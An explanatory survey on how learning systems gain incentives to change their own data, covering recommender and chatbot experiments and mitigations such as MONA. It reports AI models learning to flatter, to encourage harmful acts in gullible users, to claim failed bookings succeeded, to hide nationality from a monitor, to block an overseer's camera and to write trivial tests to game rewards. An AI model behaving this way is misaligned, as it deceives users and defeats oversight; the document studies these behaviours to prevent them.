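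The learners almost always passed both tests without the outer loop but often failed with it, although each learner's own training was as myopic as before. Failures were more common when the outer loop acted at short intervals, which gave it more chances to act before a learner's own training moved it back towards myopic behavior. They were also more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by shaping its inputs. The outer loop then copies that learner. In the dilemma, which Krueger and colleagues ran with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, the learners cooperated only when the interval was short and the population was large enough. Shuffling the learners between environments brought most of the results back to near normal.

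Surprisingly, the learners cooperated even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop also scores only the immediate reward. The example below, adapted from Krueger and colleagues, shows how this can happen. Five learners have all been cooperating when learner 1 switches to defection. None of them learns on its own, but after each step a copy of the best learner replaces the worst one.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | What the outer loop does |
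|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |

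Defection spreads once, because the first defection after cooperating earns 1/2. After that, the defectors score below the cooperators because of their own earlier defection. A copied policy inherits the environment of the learner it replaces, so learner 1 still earns −1 at step 4.

The starting mix of policies matters, at least in this simplified version. A lone cooperator among defectors scores −1 on its first step, so the outer loop eliminates it if the interval is one step. With an interval of two steps, the cooperator would score 0 on the second step, against −1/2 for the defectors, and the outer loop would copy it. In the experiments, the starting policies were random, and about half of them leaned towards cooperation.

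### Longer time scales and correlated actions

Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training reveals the incentive in two ways. It can select for results that take several steps to appear. It can also exploit the correlation between cooperating now and having a better reward, which arises because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago. They tested each explanation with an algorithm that works in only one of these ways.

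To test the effect of the longer time scale, they also used REINFORCE for the outer loop, to maximize the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Learners then cooperated only if $T$ was greater than 1. This fits the explanation, since with $T = 1$ the total never includes the later benefit of cooperating. It also shows that the problem isn't specific to population-based training.

To test the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Here the estimate was the average immediate reward after each action, and the learner acted at random 10% of the time. Let $c$ be the share of its cooperations that came right after another cooperation, and $d$ the share of its defections that did. The reward table then gives

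$$Q(\text{cooperate}) = c - 1, \qquad Q(\text{defect}) = d - \tfrac12.$$

If the current action were independent of the last one, $c$ and $d$ would be equal and defection would look better by 1/2. But a learner that prefers cooperation repeats it for long stretches, so most of its cooperations follow other cooperations. Once $c$ exceeds $d$ by more than 1/2, cooperation looks better, even though it lowers the reward at every step by 1/2.

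The learner doesn't settle there. During a cooperative stretch, its occasional random defections earn 1/2, and the estimate for defection climbs until it overtakes the one for cooperation. The learner then defects repeatedly and earns −1/2 each time after the first, so the estimate for defection soon falls. Meanwhile, the learner seldom cooperates, so the estimate for cooperation hardly changes. Once the estimate for defection drops below it, the learner goes back to cooperating.

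In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in their main results, the learner cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, and this behavior persisted when they extended the five runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. In the full set of 30 runs, ten learners cooperated this often and the other 20 settled on defection. Both estimates stayed near −0.07 in the cooperative runs, which means that about 93% of cooperations and 43% of defections followed a cooperation.

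In all of these runs, Krueger and colleagues started the learner with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. Without such a start, the learner always defected. The runs therefore show that a learner with no regard for the future can keep cooperating, but the rate of one in three is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

Stronger evidence for the correlation comes from economics. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two separate Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other without remembering past moves. They found the same cycle and called it "spontaneous coupling", because the estimates of the two learners rise and fall together. By treating learning as a continuous process, they could calculate when the cycle occurs if both learners start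 with the same estimates. If $g$ measures the attraction of joint cooperation, on a scale from 1 to 2, a cooperative solution exists when the rate of random exploration is below

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

The unit test's rewards are a rescaled version of this game with $g = 4/3$, for which the threshold is about 29%. At the unit test's 10% exploration rate, Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas predict that both estimates are near −0.05 and that the learner cooperates in about 89% of steps. Krueger and colleagues observed similar values, −0.07 and 80 to 90%, even though the formulas describe two learners instead of one learner and its past self. The cycle disappears if the learners update their estimates for both actions equally fast, which supports the explanation that the cycle depends on outdated estimates.

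*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a similar pattern for learners without memory. Constant defection is always an equilibrium. Depending on the exploration rate and the benefit of cooperating, there can also be another equilibrium in which the learners estimate the same value for both actions.

A theorem by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, explains why the learner cycles instead of settling on cooperation. They studied rewards that depend directly on the learner's policy as well as on its action. Their cases include Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory about whether to take one box or two from someone who has predicted the choice. Dividing their payoffs by ten and subtracting one gives the reward table of the unit test, with the predicted choice in place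 of the last action.

Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and its exploration fades, it can converge only to a policy whose actions are the best available given that policy. In this game that means defection, since defecting after cooperating always earns 1/2 more than cooperating again. But their theorems don't rule out a learner that never converges and still cooperates on nearly every step. So proving that a learner can converge only to myopic behavior doesn't show that it will behave myopically.

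### A simulated news recommender

To see whether the same thing could happen in a more lifelike setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which type of article the user will click. Its recommendation then changes the users in two ways:

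- The user type's loyalty rises by 0.03 times its interest in the top article. More loyal types visit more often, so this is covariate shift.
- The user type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003, after which all its interests are rescaled to a fixed overall size. This is concept shift.

A type's probability of visiting is proportional to the exponential of its loyalty, so small differences in loyalty soon produce large differences in visits. If a type with interest near the maximum of 1 visits 100 times, its loyalty rises by about 3, and it becomes about 20 times as likely to visit as a type whose loyalty hasn't changed. In the simulation, a single type usually made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

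Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall.

Accurate recommenders could cause more change just because they show people what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those under selection caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can act on the incentive once selection reveals it.

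That comparison is weaker evidence than the unit tests, because accuracy is partly a result of the shift. An audience of a single type is easier to predict, so a recommender may be above 60% because its audience has already narrowed. Selected recommenders also reach a given accuracy earlier, when less shift has built up, which could explain why they cause less shift at lower accuracy levels. The averages cover all trials, recommenders and time steps, so they don't separate these possibilities.

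The simulated users also change by design. Every user's interest in the top article grows, whatever it contains, so the audience would narrow under any recommender. Only the extra change under selection is evidence about incentives, and it depended on the settings. It appeared when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues call the model an "extremely crude representation of reality".

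### From learning algorithms to trained models

The unit tests show that an outer loop can undo the myopia of the learners inside it, but not how often this happens in practice, because their learners have only one or two parameters and one simple way to change their inputs. Population-based training also gave each learner its own environment, so the learner that took an action kept the benefit. Two recommenders with the same users would share much of that benefit, which should weaken selection for the action.

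Few researchers seem to have repeated the experiments. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote code to replicate parts of the dilemma test. The work on Q-learners is a stronger check because it found the same mechanism independently, but it doesn't cover population-based training or the recommender.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a post by one of the designers of the unit tests, proposes giving the dilemma to language models. A system is "consequence-blind" if it doesn't act to influence its environment for later benefit. Training on fixed text should make a model consequence-blind, because its predictions can't change that text. But the model might also learn to imitate people who plan ahead, and the post mentions a more speculative worry that it could develop its own goals during training.

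The test is hard to apply to a finished model because it was made for learning algorithms, and a finished model must first be told what to maximize. A prompt could explain the goal, but the result might then depend on the wording. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dilemma with rewards for the current step only. If it still cooperated, the post's author would treat that as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. A capable model might also recognize the test, especially if the original paper was in its training data, and adjust its behavior.

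That reading calls for caution because the learners in the Q-learning runs cooperated without any goals beyond the current reward. A failure would be informative only if the fine-tuning method reliably produces defection in learners that start from scratch, as plain REINFORCE did. Even then, a model might cooperate because people in its training text often do, and it would look the same as a model trying to shape its future inputs.

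## Do recommenders and chatbots act on such incentives?

What people see can change their tastes whether or not a recommender gains from the change, as happened on the news site that Krueger and colleagues simulated. So to show that a recommender acts on an incentive to change its users, a researcher has to find that it changes them more than a comparable learner that can't gain from the change.

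Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, proposed a similar test. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender influences people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

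This definition is a little too broad. Suppose reading about politics makes people more interested in politics. A recommender trained only to get the next click would learn this and show more politics to people who had already read a lot about it. Its recommendations would differ from those in a world of fixed tastes, even though it never sacrificed an immediate click to change anyone's tastes. Comparing a far-sighted recommender with a myopic one in the same world avoids this problem. Either comparison requires training the system twice and knowing what users really prefer, which is why most of the evidence comes from simulations.

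### Simulated recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender learned by Q-learning from five simulated users. The "strong left" user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This rule simplifies findings by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

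Such a rule can make it worthwhile to show people articles they dislike. Suppose ten right-wing articles are enough to raise the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. The ten articles get one click on average and the 20 left-wing articles that follow get 15, for a total of 16. Showing 30 left-wing articles from the start would get 12.

The recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the run finding out which side the user was on, and the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side. In the second half it showed mostly articles the user agreed with. It used the same strategy on left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides swapped, and on new users who weren't part of its training. It couldn't polarize the centrist user, and showed that user mainly centrist articles. A myopic recommender would have no reason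 to spend a quarter of the run on articles that few people click on, so this is good evidence that the simulated system acted on the incentive.

The incentive may have been small, however. A simple rule did about as well by recommending at random for the first third of the run and then sticking with the source that had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a largely harmless one was nearly as good. The simple rule also polarized some users by accident, so the comparison doesn't show how well a recommender could do without polarizing anyone.

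Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a myopic recommender directly with one trained for long-term engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. Users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving people towards those preferences. The researchers scored the content that users chose in three ways:

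| Preferences used to score the content | Myopic | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender got more engagement, but its content had no value by the standards users started with. The myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. Within the simulation, the difference between the two meets the standard of proof. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-term recommender would act on the incentive, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

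They also tried to predict the shift before deployment, using only the kind of data a real platform has. They trained a model on logs of simulated users and used it to estimate each recommender's effects. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender had an estimated value of 1.28 but a true value of −0.08. The model still ranked this recommender below one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences, but it greatly underestimated the shift.

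Real users may also resist by clicking less when they notice their opinions drifting. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) analyze such users in a mathematical model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* and find that these users can keep the drift within a limit they choose. The paper has no field data on how many people behave this way.

### Real recommenders

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Research on echo chambers is the nearest substitute, and its results conflict. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites randomized trials and observational studies that found echo chamber effects and others that found the opposite, and notes that systematic reviews have been inconclusive.

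Two experiments illustrate the disagreement. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change how many hostile political posts volunteers saw on X. Over ten days, this shifted the volunteers' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Nyhan and colleagues studied over 23,000 US Facebook users around the 2020 election. For three months, they cut some users' content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarization.

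Neither experiment tests for an incentive, because the researchers changed the feeds themselves. Changing the feeds seems to have moved political opinions only a little within days or months. Opinions could still drift over years, and narrower tastes, such as which kind of video someone watches, may be easier to change than politics. A direct test would randomly assign users to a recommender trained on immediate clicks or to one trained on long-term engagement, then compare the two groups' tastes outside the platform. No such test seems to have been published, although Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms such as Facebook already use reinforcement learning in their recommenders.

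### Chatbots trained for approval

A chatbot can learn from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who were themselves language models, and then trained on the replies they had rated especially well or badly. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behavior in all four settings:

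| Setting | What the model learned | Did it change users or exploit them as they were? |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | To encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user was inclined to it | Exploited their wish for approval |
| Political questions | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view | Exploited their wish for agreement |
| Booking a trip | To say that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking | Mostly exploited the fact that they couldn't see the error |
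| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user was likelier to try it | Changed what they did, which improved their later ratings |

In the first two settings, the conversation ended after one reply, so the model couldn't gain by changing how the user would rate later replies. The advice setting is the closest to auto-induced distributional shift, because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues call this unrealistic for users in general. They also didn't train a comparison model on the first rating alone, so the experiment doesn't separate the incentive to change the user from the incentive to say what immediately pleases the user.

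Most people in a therapy-style chat wouldn't reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated that setting with only 2% of users rating it highly. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and give the rest proper advice. Encouraging everyone would have earned bad ratings from the other 98%, so the model had to tell the two groups apart to get the highest score. It did this from descriptions of the users' character, such as "gullible" or "independent", and could still do it when users weren't explicitly described as gullible.

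The safeguards they tried only partly helped. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy-style chats, even when they made up 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, though, this stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

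These conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and the model didn't become significantly more harmful. So their experiments provide little evidence about slow changes in a user's tastes, where training over a long period should matter most.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something similar happened with real users in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

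The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings may not have been the only cause. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after users in A/B tests responded well.

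This looks like exploitation of preferences users already had. Many people like agreement, and a thumbs-up rewards the reply they have just read. The model may well have affected some users, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it had learned to change people so that they would give better ratings later.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But a model could then also score better by making its users easier to satisfy. A reward for single replies gives it much less opportunity to do this.

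### Competing for an audience

Companies and politicians can also train models to win over an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated readers chose between pairs of messages, and the models trained on the winners. In the version below, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. A third model judged how many messages were harmful:

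| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

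El and Zou stress the relative increases, which can look large when the starting rate is low. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 40%, from about 9 to 13 pitches out of 1,024. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled for Qwen and fell for Llama.

Some of the increases also depended on the simulated readers. When El and Zou described them by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

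They tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This matches the gain with simulated readers, but it doesn't show that the false claims won people over. The simulated readers kept the same personalities throughout and judged each pair of messages separately, so the models could exploit the readers' existing preferences but not change them.

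### The lock-in hypothesis

Users can also change even when no system is rewarded for changing them. Qiu and colleagues propose that chatbots learn people's beliefs, strengthen them by repeating them with authority, and then learn them again, until a population is stuck with a false belief.

In their mathematical model, $n$ users estimate the same unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. A chatbot pools the users' estimates and reports the result. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own estimates, so they count the same observations again and again. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the chatbot gives to the users' stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that users give to the chatbot's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the confidence already in it by $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The group locks in if

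$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 users and weights of 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group eventually finds the truth. With weights of 0.11, the product is 1.21 and confidence in the early observations grows exponentially. New observations arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because a "false" belief here is any value that isn't exactly right. If the early errors of 100 users mostly cancel out, the group could lock in to an estimate very close to the truth. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, which lowers the product, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

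They then used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority", a copy of the same model with access to all their beliefs. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one extreme. Some convergence was built in, because the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and to update their views after consulting it.

The data from real people are less clear. Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, it turned downwards at all three replacements they could test. When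 they followed the most active individual users, the estimated effect of a replacement was negative on all six measures of diversity, but statistically significant on only two.

A new version may differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. If it is better at programming, for example, people may bring it different questions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped and call the evidence preliminary. Even if the drop is real, it isn't evidence of an incentive, because the chatbot in their model only averages what people tell it and isn't rewarded when they agree.

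### Political sorting between models

A model's audience can change without anyone changing their mind, because people can switch models. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a possible feedback loop in which people choose a model that suits their politics, and the model learns from their feedback and then suits them better and others less.

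An experiment with 1,884 Americans provides evidence for the first step. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues used simulated feedback based on opinion surveys. They trained one copy of a model on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and another on feedback from 90% Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of this may be chance variation in training, and the researchers can't tell how much because they didn't compare two copies trained on the same audience. But in all five runs for each model, the copies differed on average in the expected political direction. With gentler training, the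 copies gave different answers only 3% of the time for Qwen and 4% for Mistral.

The full spiral appears only in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences between the models grew if users cared enough about political fit and the models learned fast enough from their own audiences. Most of the divergence disappeared when every model learned from the pooled feedback of all users. The experimental results are compatible both with settings in which the differences grow and with settings in which they don't.

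In the spiral, each model only adapts to the users it has, as in repeated retraining, and its new behavior affects who uses it next. As with lock-in, this doesn't require a model that benefits from changing its audience. Törnberg and colleagues haven't tested whether people would choose between models based on the differences this training produces. They suggest an experiment where people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which.

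## Can the incentive to change the data be removed?

A developer who doesn't want a news recommender to change its readers' politics can hide the incentive, remove it or forbid the behavior. Hiding the incentive keeps the same scoring rule but prevents the recommender from learning that changing readers raises its score. Removing the incentive means changing the rule so that changing readers no longer raises the score. Forbidding the behavior means banning or penalizing the change itself, whatever the reason for it.

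A recommender with no incentive to change people may still change them by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues and found that even a recommender that chose at random shifted users' tastes somewhat. They compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making people type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Removing an incentive does roughly the opposite, preventing deliberate influence but not side effects. It is therefore enough only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove.

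### Myopic training

The simplest way to hide the incentive is to train a learner only on immediate results. This worked in the unit tests until population-based training brought the incentive back. The whole process that produces the model, including any outer loop that selects among learners, therefore has to optimize only for immediate results.

Even when myopia removes the incentive to change the data, it limits what a system can learn. For example, a recommender that learns only from the current click can't learn that misleading headlines drive readers away.

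### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to protect myopic learners from an outer loop. The method trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. In the dilemma against one's past self, cooperation pays off one step later, so with swapping the reward goes to a different learner. Population-based training copies the learners that outscore the rest, so cooperating now helps a learner's competitors instead of the learner itself.

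Krueger and colleagues report that swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without an outer loop, and that it also worked on the Q-learners. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not work well in the simulated recommender.

The rerun by Farquhar and colleagues suggests why. Swapping slowed learning at first, so tastes also changed more slowly. Later, swapping made the recommenders more accurate, apparently because they had trained on more varied audiences. More accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often, and tastes eventually changed more. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that each learner eventually returns to the same copy, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

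Context swapping also needs environments that don't affect one another. A navigation company might rotate models between distant cities, but a social network's users can't be separated as cleanly.

### Ignoring gains through one variable

A *path-specific objective* removes the incentive by changing how the score is calculated. Farquhar and colleagues start from a causal diagram. For a recommender, one chain of arrows runs from the recommendation through the article on the page to the click, and another runs through the reader's tastes. The recommender can have an incentive to control tastes only if some chain of arrows leads from the recommendation through tastes to its score.

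The method cuts the arrow from the recommendation to tastes, but only in the calculation of the score. Let $a$ be the recommendation, $\bar a$ a default recommendation, and $Z_a$ the tastes that follow from $a$. The score changes from

$$U(a, Z_a) \quad\text{to}\quad U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

The recommender gets credit for the clicks it would have received if tastes had developed as they do under the default. In the earlier example, a recommender could raise its total from 12 clicks to 16 by provoking a left-wing reader with 10 right-wing articles before showing 20 left-wing ones. If the calculation holds the reader's click rate on left-wing articles at its original 40%, provoking the reader yields only $1 + 20 \times 0.4 = 9$ clicks, fewer than the 12 it would get without doing so.

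An agent trained this way can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path has a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The long path has a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective that treats the person as still standing there, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

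In the news simulation, the researchers changed the selection score in population-based training, the outer loop that had caused the problem. They treated changing users' tastes as off limits but allowed recommenders to build loyalty. Across 100 runs, tastes changed less than under ordinary selection, with little effect on accuracy or loyalty, and training took less than 15% longer. Tastes still drifted somewhat as a side effect.

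Finding $Z_{\bar a}$ is the hard part. We can't observe the same reader both responding and not responding to a recommendation, and Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't in general identify these effects over more than one step. The calculation therefore needs a simulator or strong assumptions. In practice, it may also be hard to separate a reader's tastes from their loyalty, which the simulation stores as separate numbers.

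### Who chooses the baseline?

Another approach is to penalize the recommender in proportion to how far users' tastes have moved from a baseline. Carroll and colleagues tested such a penalty on their simulated users. The penalty can discourage accidental changes as well as profitable ones, but someone has to choose the baseline.

Suppose a reader's interest in cooking starts at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would rise to 0.5 with a feed that shows the newest articles first, but a recommender raises it to 0.6. The shift is 0.4 if we measure from the starting point, but only 0.1 if we measure from where the newest-first feed would have left the reader. If we use the starting point as the baseline, we count all learning as damage. We can allow for learning by using the newest-first feed instead, but then we assume that the feed's own influence is acceptable.

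A penalty also gives the recommender an incentive to steer people towards the baseline. If the baseline is 0.5 and a reader's interest in cooking is still 0.2, the recommender gains by raising that interest. A path-specific objective needs a baseline too, but uses it only to calculate the clicks, so the recommender gains nothing by moving the reader's tastes in either direction.

A platform has a commercial reason to pick a lenient baseline. Users could choose their own, but earlier recommendations may have shaped their choice. If a regulator chose it, the state would be deciding how political opinions ought to develop. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it may be unethical to write down any ranking of people's political views. They also say that, as designers, they don't know what good behavior towards users' preferences would be, a question that better measurement wouldn't settle.

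### Approval instead of outcomes

Myopic training discards useful foresight along with harmful foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore the useful part by having an overseer supply it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. After each step, the agent receives

$$r = r^{I} + r^{A},$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. Training credits each step only with its own $r$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so the agent can learn to prepare the ground for a high score in ways that no overseer understands.

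The researchers tested MONA in three settings where an early action changes the data or the measurement behind a later score. MONA used the same rewards as the comparison method, so it had no extra information.

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.
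- **Loan decisions.** A model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
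- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ended the task. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box. The MONA agent did not.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates for the camera task from data the MONA team released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs, while MONA agents never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

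In MONA, the overseer's approval of an action must not depend on what happens after it. An overseer who waited for the real outcome and rewarded it would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to convey nationality to the copy in a hidden form.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A chatbot can still flatter its user, and an agent can still try to mislead the overseer about the current action. A developer who trains many MONA agents and keeps the one with the highest total reward could also select for the behavior that MONA was meant to prevent.

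Agents trained with MONA perform worse when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in a 2016 game of Go that experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems.

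Overseers also make mistakes. The camera task used nearly ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. When noise was added to this approval in the original experiments, some settings still worked, but agents had to plan further ahead. Heath replaced the calculated approval with a classifier trained on examples. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Training lasted about 1,500 steps instead of around a million, and most settings had only one training run. The agent could barely push a box, so it had little chance to cheat, and this result provides almost no evidence about safety with imperfect approval.

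### Forecasts with several true values

A public forecaster can gain from its influence within a single step, so its scoring rule matters more than its time horizon. In the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, publishing a 10%, 60% or 90% forecast of a bank run would make that the actual probability. Among these honest forecasts, 10% and 90% each have an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for 60%. Squared error therefore rewards the two more predictable outcomes equally, although one is a probable rescue and the other a probable collapse. If the lowest self-fulfilling forecast were 20% instead of 10%, its expected error would be 0.16, and 90% would have the best score among the honest forecasts.

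Repeated retraining has no such bias. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest this kind of training as a safer alternative to maximizing the score. But the starting point determines the result. With their bank-run formula, retraining settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%.

### Changing the scoring rule

Could a different scoring rule make honesty pay? For a yes-or-no outcome, let $f(p)$ be the probability that results from publishing $p$, and let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest forecast. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero shows how far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth:

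$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

For squared error, the last fraction is $p - \tfrac12$. The coin that responds to predictions has $f' = 0.2$ and a best-scoring forecast of 83.3%, so the gap is $0.2 \times 0.333 = 0.067$. This matches the difference between that forecast and the coin's true chance of 76.7%.

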